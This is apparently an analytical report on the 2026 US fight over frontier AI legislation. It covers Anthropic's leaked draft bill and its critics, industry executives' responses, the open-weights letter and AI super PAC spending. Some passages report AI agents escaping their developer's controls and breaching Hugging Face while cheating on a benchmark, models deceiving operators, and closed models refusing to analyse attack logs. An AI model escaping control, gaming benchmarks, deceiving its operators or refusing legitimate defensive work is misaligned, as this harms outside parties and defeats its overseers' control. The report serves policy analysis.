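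Amodei's plan had three steps, each with a different request to governments. In the first, frontier developers would give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to this step immediately and asked governments to require it of the other frontier developers.

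Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. He wrote that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support. Finally, he wanted the United States and other democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

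The first request would have been the easiest for Congress to grant, because the Senate bill could have required embedded evaluators. None of the terms Reuters described would have required them. Loosening antitrust rules, which restrict agreements between competitors, would have been much more controversial. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

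Altman and Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, both responded favourably to the essay, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Semafor was probably referring to these responses when it noted apparent agreement among chief executives on the Monday. Karpf was unconvinced and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police and regulate itself. Semafor attributed the same objection to Anthropic over the Senate talks. Karpf also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race. This counts somewhat against the second step, because a limit on everyone's speed tends to favour whoever is ahead. It counts less against embedded evaluators, who would bring outside scrutiny to Anthropic whatever its motives.

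More than a month after Amodei published his essay, Anthropic was still working out "if or how" it could turn his newest ideas into policy language, according to Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs. The company had already turned its older ideas into a draft bill.

### The draft bill

Politico published the draft on October 16. Three people with knowledge of the effort told Politico that Anthropic's representatives had been quietly pitching it to lawmakers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthropic confirmed the draft was genuine. A spokesperson said it represented the proposals in the June framework and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that the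 company had been offering the draft "as late as September", which would mean it was circulating during the Senate talks.

Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a developer and its frontier models. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment was "not contingent on the evaluations' results". Companies pay their financial auditors on similar terms, but those auditors need a licence. Anthropic's draft set no standards or licensing requirements for evaluators and let them certify themselves, according to Hashim's (2026) article for the AI newsletter Transformer, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

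An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to report it to the department within 72 hours. According to Bot Mutiny, this period would start at the end of the assessment. An evaluator that noticed such a risk on the first day of a month-long assessment could therefore wait until the month was over to report it, unless another provision required an earlier warning.

To stop the model after the report, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case that the model was dangerous, separate from anything the evaluator had said. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Judges usually give some weight to an agency's technical findings, but under this rule they would have to assess the evidence for themselves. They would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would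 do to the developer, users and the public.

The court could block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a model evading its developer's controls, or a cyberattack. The list left out nuclear weapons, which made up half of Cruz's short list. It also left out automated research, the fourth risk in the June framework, although that could presumably count if it led to one of the listed dangers.

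The Hugging Face breach shows how strict these conditions would be. It was a cyberattack by agents that had escaped their developer's controls, so it would have matched two of the listed causes. But by Amodei's own description, it came nowhere near $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties. To block the model responsible, the department would have had to persuade a judge that something far worse was about to happen.

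Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that no other agency or official could suspend a model under the draft. Hashim added that the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending one because of catastrophic risk. It would override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI, including those in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It would leave laws on child safety and civil rights in place.

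Hashim found some of the draft's provisions better than those of the FRONTIER Act. He praised its company security requirements and wrote that it included ways to handle the risks of automated AI research and containment failures, in which a model escapes its developer's control. He did not describe these provisions in detail. In June Anthropic had wanted developers to protect their whole development environment against outsiders and insiders, and to regularly attack their own defenses to find weaknesses.

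Anthropic's draft would have given the government less power to stop a release than the reported Senate terms, which seemed to let the government block a model first and leave the company to sue. Under the draft, the government would have had to win in court first, unless the court granted an emergency order. The Senate negotiators were also considering sending government auditors into companies, while Anthropic's draft relied on evaluators whom the developer could choose and pay. Anthropic had reportedly worried that the Senate talks would let the industry police itself, but its own draft was open to the same criticism.

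### The objections and Cimino's replies

Cimino answered the critics on X within three days of the leak. He wrote that the draft put the framework into legislative language because federal policymakers wanted to know what the framework would look like as a bill. He added that Anthropic had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices and that it did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz did not accept this defence. He wrote that everyone understands a draft bill is a request and not a wish list, and he objected that Anthropic seemed content with so little.

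#### Evaluators

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, argued that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". This is the evaluator shopping that Anthropic had warned about in June. The ban on payments tied to results would not prevent it, because an evaluator paid the same whatever it finds still wants the developer to hire it again. Random assignment or pooled funding would have addressed the problem, but the draft let developers pay evaluators directly and, by Hashim's account, set no standards for them.

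Cimino came closest to answering Bullock's objection when he promised, in his remarks on state law, to make it clearer that states would keep an important role in setting standards for independent evaluators. That would help in California, which had just passed two laws on AI auditors and assessors. But it answers the objection only partly, because standards would depend on which states chose to write them, and a developer might still look for an evaluator where the rules were loosest.

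#### Blocking a model

Nathan Calvin, the Encode lawyer who had earlier fought OpenAI over state laws, reacted most strongly, saying the draft made him "viscerally angry". He noted that under the draft, the court would weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm to the public of leaving it available. He also thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it is under existing law, because states could no longer seek one. Hashim agreed that the draft arguably made it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release.

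Cimino replied that Anthropic wanted the Commerce Department to be able to ask a court to block a model that had dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. He wanted the court to act quickly in an emergency, as courts can over workplace or chemical hazards. But he argued that the power to halt a model was substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. He accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also wrote that the draft would not replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls.

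Mowshowitz thought the comparison with workplace safety worked against Cimino. Under section 13 of the workplace safety law, he wrote, the secretary can obtain a temporary restraining order without notice, which is close to stopping the danger first and arguing about it afterwards. He wanted the same approach for AI models, with a quick challenge in court, because some mistakes with frontier AI might be irreversible. He also pointed out that the evaluator, probably chosen by the developer, might be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

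Cimino's reply does not answer Calvin's objection. It defends judicial control, which Calvin was not attacking, and does not address the one-sided list of harms for the court to consider. The reference to national security powers partly answers the claim about existing law, since the federal government would keep some tools, but those powers would not help a state that wanted to go to court. Cimino did promise that states would keep a role in regulating "a lab's capacity to shut down a model", but requiring developers to be able to switch off a model would not by itself give states the power to have it switched off.

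Anthropic's June framework had also already addressed Mowshowitz's demand for speed. Its provisional remedy would have taken effect at once and expired if no court upheld it, which would also have provided the protection against abuse that Cimino wanted. The framework would have let an agency stop a developer from deploying further models for skipping an evaluation or denying an evaluator access, even if no disaster was imminent. According to press accounts, the October draft allowed a blocking order only when a disaster was imminent.

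#### The threshold

Critics also thought the thresholds of $1 billion and 50 casualties were too high. Cimino replied that Anthropic had taken the figures directly from California law, and that the thresholds would not release companies from liability or restrict the government's other tools. He conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" but offered no new figure.

California's SB 53 is a weaker precedent than Cimino suggested. It uses these figures to define the catastrophic risks that developers must plan for and disclose. In Anthropic's draft, they determined when the government could intervene, and the danger also had to be imminent. A high figure does less harm in a disclosure law, because a company that has to plan for the largest disasters will probably also notice smaller ones. In a law about blocking models, a high figure means the government cannot block a model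 over any danger that falls below it.

Mowshowitz called the thresholds a compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted them lower, and an industry that wanted them higher. He thought that politics had since moved towards the worried side, citing incidents such as the Hugging Face breach as examples, and that Anthropic was therefore offering outdated terms. Cimino's concession is a partial acceptance of this argument. Whether it meets the objection depends on the figure Anthropic eventually proposes.

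#### State laws

Cimino conceded the most on preemption, admitting that the language was "not precise enough" and promising to revise it. He wrote that Anthropic had said since 2024 that Congress should override state law on AI safety only if it passed a very strong federal standard, and that any override should be "scalpel-like". The draft already preserved state common law on liability and let states protect children and whistleblowers. He said one reason to include preemption was that some members of Congress were very reluctant to pass a bill that did not constrain regulation.

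His reply addresses the complaint that the override was too wide, but not the complaint about what states would get in return, which Mowshowitz said was not "a very strong federal standard". The draft also fell short of Anthropic's own condition for preemption, which was that federal law match the strongest measures in the company's framework. It had no licensing or standards for evaluators, and its power to block models was narrower than some of the options Anthropic had listed. Narrowing the preemption would reduce what states lost, but the bill would still need stronger federal rules to meet Anthropic's condition.

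#### Updating the rules

Hashim's remaining objection was that the law could not adapt. The Commerce Department would never be able to set standards for evaluators or decide what counted as a safe model. With state laws overridden, strengthening the rules would require another act of Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said that if Congress was going to preempt many state safety laws, it should at least create a federal regime "that can evolve in time". In June, Anthropic had recommended that an agency review, at least once a year, which developers the law covered, and suggested that rulemaking could play a broader role.

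According to Hashim, Cimino suggested that Anthropic would address some of the draft's other problems in future policy proposals. Those proposals might improve the next bill, but they would be of no use once this one became law, because each would have to get through Congress, and Hashim complained that only Congress could then strengthen the rules.

#### Anthropic's motives

Hashim thought Anthropic had written the draft to protect itself after a "capricious executive branch" targeted it. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quoted, wrote that the draft looked as it did because Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it worried about the government's ability to enforce rules on everyone. He cited the government's treatment of Fable 5, an Anthropic model, as an example of blocking that already happened in practice, and called the method "terrible" and ad hoc.

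That experience would explain why Anthropic's draft made officials go through a judge to act against its models and barred other agencies from suspending them. Cimino's remarks about abuse are consistent with this explanation. But the concern was not new in October. Anthropic's June framework had already listed safeguards against government overreach, balanced by strong powers and strict conditions for evaluators. Most of the safeguards survived in the draft, while much of the rest did not. Fear of the government does not easily explain the weak rules for evaluators, who are private bodies. Hashim's other explanation, that commercial interests had won out over safety, accounts for those rules better, although haste or poor drafting could too.

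### After the leak

The leak hurt Anthropic's standing with the groups that had shared its doubts about the Senate talks. On October 20, *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as "on the defensive". Its chief executive tried again at the end of November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which offered "an early outline" of legislation based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on speed to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The last three returned to ideas in the September essay and went well beyond what press accounts describe in the leaked draft. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the outline had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

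On December 7 Amodei gave his account of the leaked draft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He said that some congressional offices had asked for language reflecting Anthropic's approach, and that his team had gone too far by producing a complete document with overly broad preemption language. He described it as something short of a formal bill and said he had not read it. In October the company's spokesperson had called it "this bill" and said it represented Anthropic's proposals. Amodei maintained that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed, and promised to lobby in person at both the state and federal levels.

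Seven weeks after Cimino promised new language on preemption, Anthropic had apparently not published a revised draft, and EconoTimes did not mention one. Anthropic may have sent a revision privately to congressional offices, as it did with the first draft.

It is also unclear whether Thune, Cruz or Klobuchar received the first draft. Cimino wrote only that it had gone to offices "working on these issues", which describes the three senators but also Obernolte and Trahan in the House. If the negotiators had the draft in September, they knew that it gave the government less power to stop a release than their bill reportedly did. Anthropic would then have found it hard to persuade them that their bill was too soft on the industry.

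## Other developers, trade associations and industry-funded campaign groups

### What the executives endorsed on September 12

The agreement among AI executives that Semafor noticed on Monday, September 14, had formed within nine hours the previous Saturday. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published his essay on slowing AI development at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI division (formerly xAI), quoted the essay on X and added "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", although the details needed work.

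In the posts Berkowitz quoted, Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed a slower pace but did not mention the Senate talks or any bill. In a slowdown, developers would limit how fast they improved their models, probably by agreement with one another. The Senate draft reportedly set no such limit, but would have required developers to take reasonable precautions and allowed the government to block particular models. A company could sincerely want a slowdown but oppose the bill, or support the bill without wanting a slowdown.

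Sam Altman welcomed a "federal framework" of safety standards, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported, but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. He also promised to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. In an interview released the same day, he said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. AI-related stocks fell around the world on Monday, which suggests that investors took the executives seriously.

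The "sudden appearance of alignment" that Gold and Wu described did not extend to Congress. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told CNN on Sunday that he favoured a "partnership" with AI companies, which falls short of a legal duty. The industry was also divided, and by Tuesday the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly rejected a coordinated slowdown.

Berkowitz suggested that the Saturday statements had a political motive, since publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown designed by others at a time when Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. That may be true of some of the executives, but it explains less about Altman and Amodei, whose companies had both asked for binding federal rules in June, before the summer's incidents alarmed Congress.

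### Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, Meta and Nvidia

None of these five companies is known to have taken a public position on the Senate talks in September, though any may have lobbied senators in private. Their leaders commented on slowing down and on regulation in general. Huamani (2026) collected many of these remarks in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, published by the Associated Press (AP) on September 16.

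Hassabis had the most developed plan, a standards body for frontier AI that he proposed earlier in 2026. It would work out how to assess models and test them in areas relevant to national security. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. He thought the industry would probably have to fund the AI body so that it could "attract world-class technical talent" and afford the computing power for large tests.

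The reported Senate draft would have given similar work to auditors sent by the commerce secretary. Industry money would make it easier for the body Hassabis proposed to hire good testers, but it would also invite the complaint about self-policing that sceptics had made about the Senate talks. The comparison with stockbrokers partly answers that complaint, because brokers who deal with the public generally have to join their regulator, which can fine them or bar them from the business. Huamani did not report whether Hassabis wanted the AI body to have similar powers. Without them, a developer could presumably ignore a bad result.

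Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" and liked the idea of evaluators working inside companies. He objected to frontier developers leading the effort alone, writing that it "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities", and wanted other countries and academic researchers to take part. He did not ask for a federal law in the remarks the AP quoted. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, shared the aim of developing advanced AI safely. He worried about people treating models, particularly Anthropic's Claude, as if they were human, which he thought increased the risks.

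Musk's praise for Amodei's essay is weak evidence that he supports federal testing. He had told the Economist that summer that it was "quite difficult" for someone in government to know whether a model should be released if that person lacked deep technical understanding and was not "driving the frontier of AI". CAISI's researchers might have the technical understanding, but they are hardly driving the frontier. Musk wanted competitors to review one another's new models for a week or two, because they could find problems and had an incentive to "keep the others honest". They would also have an incentive to exaggerate what they found, and every developer would have to show its unreleased work to its rivals. Musk was speaking before Reuters described the Senate draft, so he was not commenting on it, but his remarks apply directly to the idea of officials blocking releases.

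Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded to the Saturday statements in a post on X on September 15. He wrote that each lab was responsible for training safely and already had good reason to slow down when safety demanded it. He gave the example of Meta, which had delayed its AI agent Muse over safety and security concerns without first calling on everyone else to do the same, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for Fortune in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*. Zuckerberg was still making this case late in the month, when he accepted that companies could pause their own development over safety concerns, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

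His argument against coordination between companies doesn't show what he thought of a duty of care, under which each company would still be responsible for its own models.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, went further than Zuckerberg. "We don't need any new laws, we don't need new regulations," he said, because market forces were already at work. Taken literally, that rules out any mandatory federal testing, including the Senate's. Of the five companies' leaders, only Huang opposed new laws so plainly in the remarks that the AP and Fortune carried. At the Dreamforce conference on September 15, he said that companies should pause if they noticed that a product was unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can". Nvidia mainly sells chips to AI developers, so a safety law for frontier models would have affected it less directly than the others, but anything that slowed its customers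 could have reduced their demand for chips.

### The case against new mandates

Huang and Zuckerberg believed that developers already had enough reason to be careful. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them," Zuckerberg wrote, and added that companies faced "significant liability" if their models caused harm. President Trump made a related argument on September 14, when he said the government already had adequate authority to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Rozen took this as a sign that Trump would not sign a bill with new rules for AI. If Zuckerberg and Trump were right, a new law would mostly add paperwork to duties that customers, courts and prosecutors already enforced.

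This works best for finished products. Customers will abandon an agent that ignores their instructions, so Meta had a commercial reason to fix Muse before releasing it. But when OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July, they harmed an outside company, and OpenAI's customers had no obvious part in it. The models broke in while trying to cheat on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Liability law lets the victim of such a breach sue, but only after the damage, and no developer could pay for the deaths that a biological weapon might cause. The Senate negotiators were trying to prevent harm on that scale.

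Huang also said that a company did not have to choose between speed and safety. If so, a developer that already tested its models thoroughly would lose little by having to prove it. To argue for "no new laws", Huang would also have to show that the government would do the checking slowly or badly. Musk's doubts about officials could support that claim, though he and Huang disagreed about whether the industry should slow down.

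David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, was suspicious of the companies asking for rules. Late on September 12 he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by established companies to use regulation to protect themselves from competitors.

Sacks had some grounds for this. A company with billions of dollars in revenue can pay for auditors and lawyers far more easily than a new competitor, and frontier developers were already giving congressional staff their views on the draft. OpenAI and Anthropic met part of the dare by agreeing to admit outside evaluators before any law required it, but admitting evaluators does not by itself slow development. Whether the Senate bill would have protected incumbents depended largely on which developers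 it covered, and the negotiators had not announced a threshold.

Sacks and other influential people in Silicon Valley also argued that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Amodei had conceded much of this in his essay, writing that if the democracies slowed by more than American companies' lead, Chinese projects would "pull ahead, creating significant national security risk".

It is a serious objection to slowing down alone. It has less force against the Senate draft, because none of the reported terms limited how fast a company could train its models. If the government blocked a release, the developer would still have the model and what it learned from building it, but would lose sales and time. The lost time would matter more if the American lead were only a few months. Senators could have kept the tests and reduced these losses by setting short deadlines for the government's testing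 and for any court case.

### The open-weights letter

Many of the companies that doubted the case for regulation had already cooperated on a narrower issue, open-weight models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives the text of an open letter on the subject, dated July 24. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists the 25 original signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral. None of them sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

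The signatories argued that open models let start-ups and universities build on advanced AI without training it from scratch, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They admitted that released weights were "beyond the original developer's control" and that people could modify a model in ways that were hard to trace. But they thought closed models were also dangerous, because outsiders could not detect some of their failures and a few providers would become single points of failure. The signatories wanted the government to expand access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also opposed sweeping limits on distillation, in which a developer uses one model's outputs to train another.

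The Hugging Face breach gave both sides of this argument some evidence. Axios reported that commercial closed models refused on security grounds to analyse the logs of the attack, so Hugging Face used open models that it could run itself. This supports the signatories' claim that defenders need models under their own control. Amodei objects that a developer cannot revoke or update copies of an open model if it discovers a dangerous ability too late. This would apply to an attacker's copy as well as to Hugging Face's.

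The signatories' immediate worry was probably the White House. Four days before the letter appeared, reports emerged that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, many of which are open. The letter does not mention China by name or refer to a Senate bill, and it came out seven weeks before Reuters first described the draft.

Google and OpenAI signed the letter within days, and by August 3 it had more than 270 signatories, including SpaceX and Amazon. Anthropic did not sign. Axios suggested that a company's business model helped predict its view of open weights. Nvidia gains from every new model that needs its chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic make money by selling access to models that only they control. This explanation fits Nvidia and Anthropic well, but OpenAI and Google signed even though they offered mostly closed models, perhaps because the letter placed no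 obligation on them. Nvidia followed the letter on July 27 with the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose founding members included SpaceX's AI division. The alliance wanted regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

Companies that signed the letter could still support the Senate talks, as OpenAI did in September. But some of the signatories' principles would have been awkward for the negotiators. The signatories praised "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", whereas a law against catastrophic risk has to act before the harm happens. A power to block releases would also have mattered most for open models, because the government could order a company to withdraw a closed model after release, but an open one can only be stopped beforehand. Senators would have had to either apply the power to open models, against the wishes of many signatories, or exempt them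 and accept a large gap in the law.

### Trade associations and Andreessen Horowitz

The trade associations' views on the September draft are not established. TechNet, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), BSA, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) and Chamber of Progress all lobby in Washington on technology policy, and a bill like this one would have been a natural subject for them. The unnamed lobbyists in Rozen's articles could have represented trade associations, individual companies or advocacy groups, so the articles don't show whether the associations opposed the draft or stayed silent.

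Trade associations might have struggled to agree on more than general principles. Google and Meta, for instance, have long both been members of CCIA. In the week when the Senate draft became public, Google DeepMind's Hassabis endorsed the direction of Amodei's plan, while Meta's Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. An association with members on both sides could more easily have asked for clear definitions and uniform rules than taken a position on who should stop a release.

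The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was an original signatory of the open-weights letter, alongside the start-up investor Y Combinator and the American Innovators Network, an advocacy group for start-ups. The firm has a financial interest in the subject because it makes money when young companies grow, and they have fewer resources for compliance than OpenAI or Google. The letter does not show what the firm thought of the Senate's terms. The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, made a much larger commitment by paying for a campaign to change who sat in Congress.

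### The campaign groups and their donors

Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts for or against candidates. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave it $12.5 million in its first months (Bloomberg Government, *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul*, 2026). By the election each had given $25 million, according to Fortune's review of the filings (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the biggest donors.

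Leading the Future is often said to have started with about $100 million. That figure presumably included pledges, because it and its affiliates had $49.6 million in hand at the start of 2026. In the second quarter, the group gave $10 million each to Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. It still had $31.5 million at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

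A rival network, Public First, appeared a few months after Leading the Future to counter its influence. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026), published in the Intercept, reported that Amodei gave it $1 million of his own money. Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit associated with the network, but stipulated that the money could not go towards elections. If the nonprofit kept to that condition, Public First's election spending came from other donors, and it is wrong to attribute all of it to Anthropic. The company still helped the network as a whole, because the nonprofit did not have to raise that money elsewhere for its other work.

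Leading the Future wanted Congress to pass what it called a "national regulatory framework for AI". The news site NOTUS described the phrase as an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws, something Congress had twice failed to do in 2025. Zac Moffatt, one of the group's strategists, told Fox News that it backed candidates who understood the need for a national framework. Public First, a rival group, wanted stronger safeguards than Leading the Future did.

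These demands concerned the general direction of policy. The Senate draft reportedly offered some of the preemption that Leading the Future wanted, but it also included a duty of care and a power to block models, which fit badly with the network's preference for light regulation. The Senate negotiators had to trade preemption against rules of this kind. The network asked candidates only for a "national framework", which left open the hardest question, whether it would accept such a trade.

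Brockman's donations also don't establish OpenAI's position. In June, Leading the Future spent heavily against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Brockman, OpenAI's president, was among the main funders of that campaign, yet a month later Lehane publicly praised the law's approach. A member of Congress could reasonably have wondered whether Brockman or Lehane better represented OpenAI.

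### Spending and results in 2026

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to figures Stan took from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Most of it went into primaries. Sledge counted $50.7 million in primary spending by the two networks, including $21.3 million for or against Bores in New York's 12th congressional district. Stan put the total for that race slightly higher, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future and about $15 million from Public First. By either count, the race took more than a quarter of the $79 million.

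Bores lost to Micah Lasher, the result Leading the Future had spent money to achieve. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so it was not a clear victory over AI regulation. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) cautioned that the result was neither simply proof that super PAC money works nor a sign that future candidates would avoid the subject. Whatever Lasher's views, the race was an expensive loss for Public First.

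Accounts of the groups' records in other primaries differ. Leading the Future claimed successes in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois. After the Illinois primaries in March, however, Brown (2026) reported for the AP that the AI and cryptocurrency industries had "spent big and lost often" there. Both accounts can be true, because the network backs many candidates, some of whom would have won without its help.

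Super PACs can also improve their win rates by spending on safe seats. White (2026) points out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs did this by spreading small sums among candidates who were almost certain to win, which also rewarded friendly politicians. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, also mostly on safe seats. Shortly before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of the campaign finance watchdog Public Citizen said the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

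Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. This was the AI industry's largest spending on a competitive race in November. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." According to Fortune's tally, most Republicans backed by either AI network in the closest races also lost. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

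*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that candidates backed by the two industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by November 4. This tally is a poor measure of the AI groups' performance because most of the money behind the losses came from cryptocurrency groups. Those groups supplied about $170 million of the $250 million in total spending, including some $64 million for the Ohio Senate race, which they lost.

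Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". This overstates its own side's success, since its candidates had suffered too and its most expensive campaign had ended in defeat in June. National politics explains part of what happened to the Republicans in both networks, because Democrats won control of Congress that night. Local anger over data centres, the large computing sites that AI depends on, explains more of it. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that this anger had helped to shape key races, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. People who voted against data centres over electricity bills did not necessarily have a view on who should test frontier models.

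Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank.

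## Who should set the standards, test the models and stop a release

### The self-policing charge

Semafor reported on September 14 that sceptics thought the Senate talks could let the industry police itself, but it did not give their reasoning. Their argument probably starts with the duty of care, because somebody has to decide which precautions are "reasonable". A developer that already has a safety policy will say that following it is enough. If the developer also runs the tests, or chooses and pays the firm that runs them, it controls most of the evidence about whether its precautions work. An official who sees only that evidence will seldom have grounds to object. The developer can then comply with the new law without changing its practices, and tell customers and courts that it meets a federal standard.

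Who sets the standard matters even when the company does the testing. Pharmaceutical companies pay for trials of their own drugs, but the Food and Drug Administration decides what the trials must show and whether a drug may go on sale. Quartz (2026) reported that in June Amodei compared AI to cars, aviation and pharmaceuticals, which all have binding safety rules. As with drugs, an AI developer could run its own tests without policing itself, as long as the government set the standard and judged the results. An outside auditor changes little if it only checks that a developer follows a policy the developer wrote.

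### The coalition letter of September 16

Two days after the Semafor report, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 19 other organisations took the complaint to Thune and the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, in a letter. Some signatories work mainly on AI, including Encode AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Others are consumer and civic groups such as Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and Common Cause. Five people also signed as individuals, including Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had lost his congressional primary in June.

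The coalition wanted the government to set binding standards and require independent audits of AI models. It welcomed the companies' recent promises of openness but objected that these went "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". It also asked Congress to set minimum federal standards that states could exceed.

The signatories cited the summer's incidents as evidence and wrote that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. This evidence supports the demand for audits better than the demand for government standards. If a company can decide what outsiders learn about an incident, as Blumenthal alleged OpenAI had done, a legal right of access would help. But the incidents don't show that federal officials would write better standards than the companies' own engineers.

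The coalition neither named an agency to write the standards nor asked for a power to block releases. ARI had been more specific in its own papers. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) proposed federal standards based on the best industry practice, the government's technical analysis and independent expertise, with government examiners to check compliance. Companies would still have influenced the standards, but the government would have made the final decision. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* also called for a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for pausing or prohibiting a model when its developer broke clear standards or the model posed substantial risks to public safety.

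### Cantwell's demand for government testing

Cantwell wanted federal scientists to test the most powerful models. In her post on X that September, which Rozen quoted, she wrote that meaningful legislation would require this testing at the national laboratories. Experts there would assess whether a model could enable sophisticated cyberattacks or help someone develop biological or nuclear weapons. The laboratories are federal research centres, and some design nuclear weapons. Their scientists can compare a model's answers with classified knowledge, which most private evaluators cannot lawfully see.

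Klobuchar's public demand that developers "work with government experts" was looser, because a developer might meet it by running the tests itself and taking advice. Stan described the fight over the bill as being about who runs the tests, which fits the two Democrats' wording.

On October 7 Cantwell published a broader plan, which the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) summarised. Under it, NIST would write and regularly update measurable standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The standards would cover cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of human control; and agents that escape secure test environments. Open-source models would get specialised standards.

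Government and independent experts would both test the models. An unnamed committee aide said in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) that tests for help with biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while a private tester might be better at finding out whether agents deceive their operators. This is a narrower role for government scientists than Cantwell demanded in September, when she wanted the national laboratories to test for cyberattacks too.

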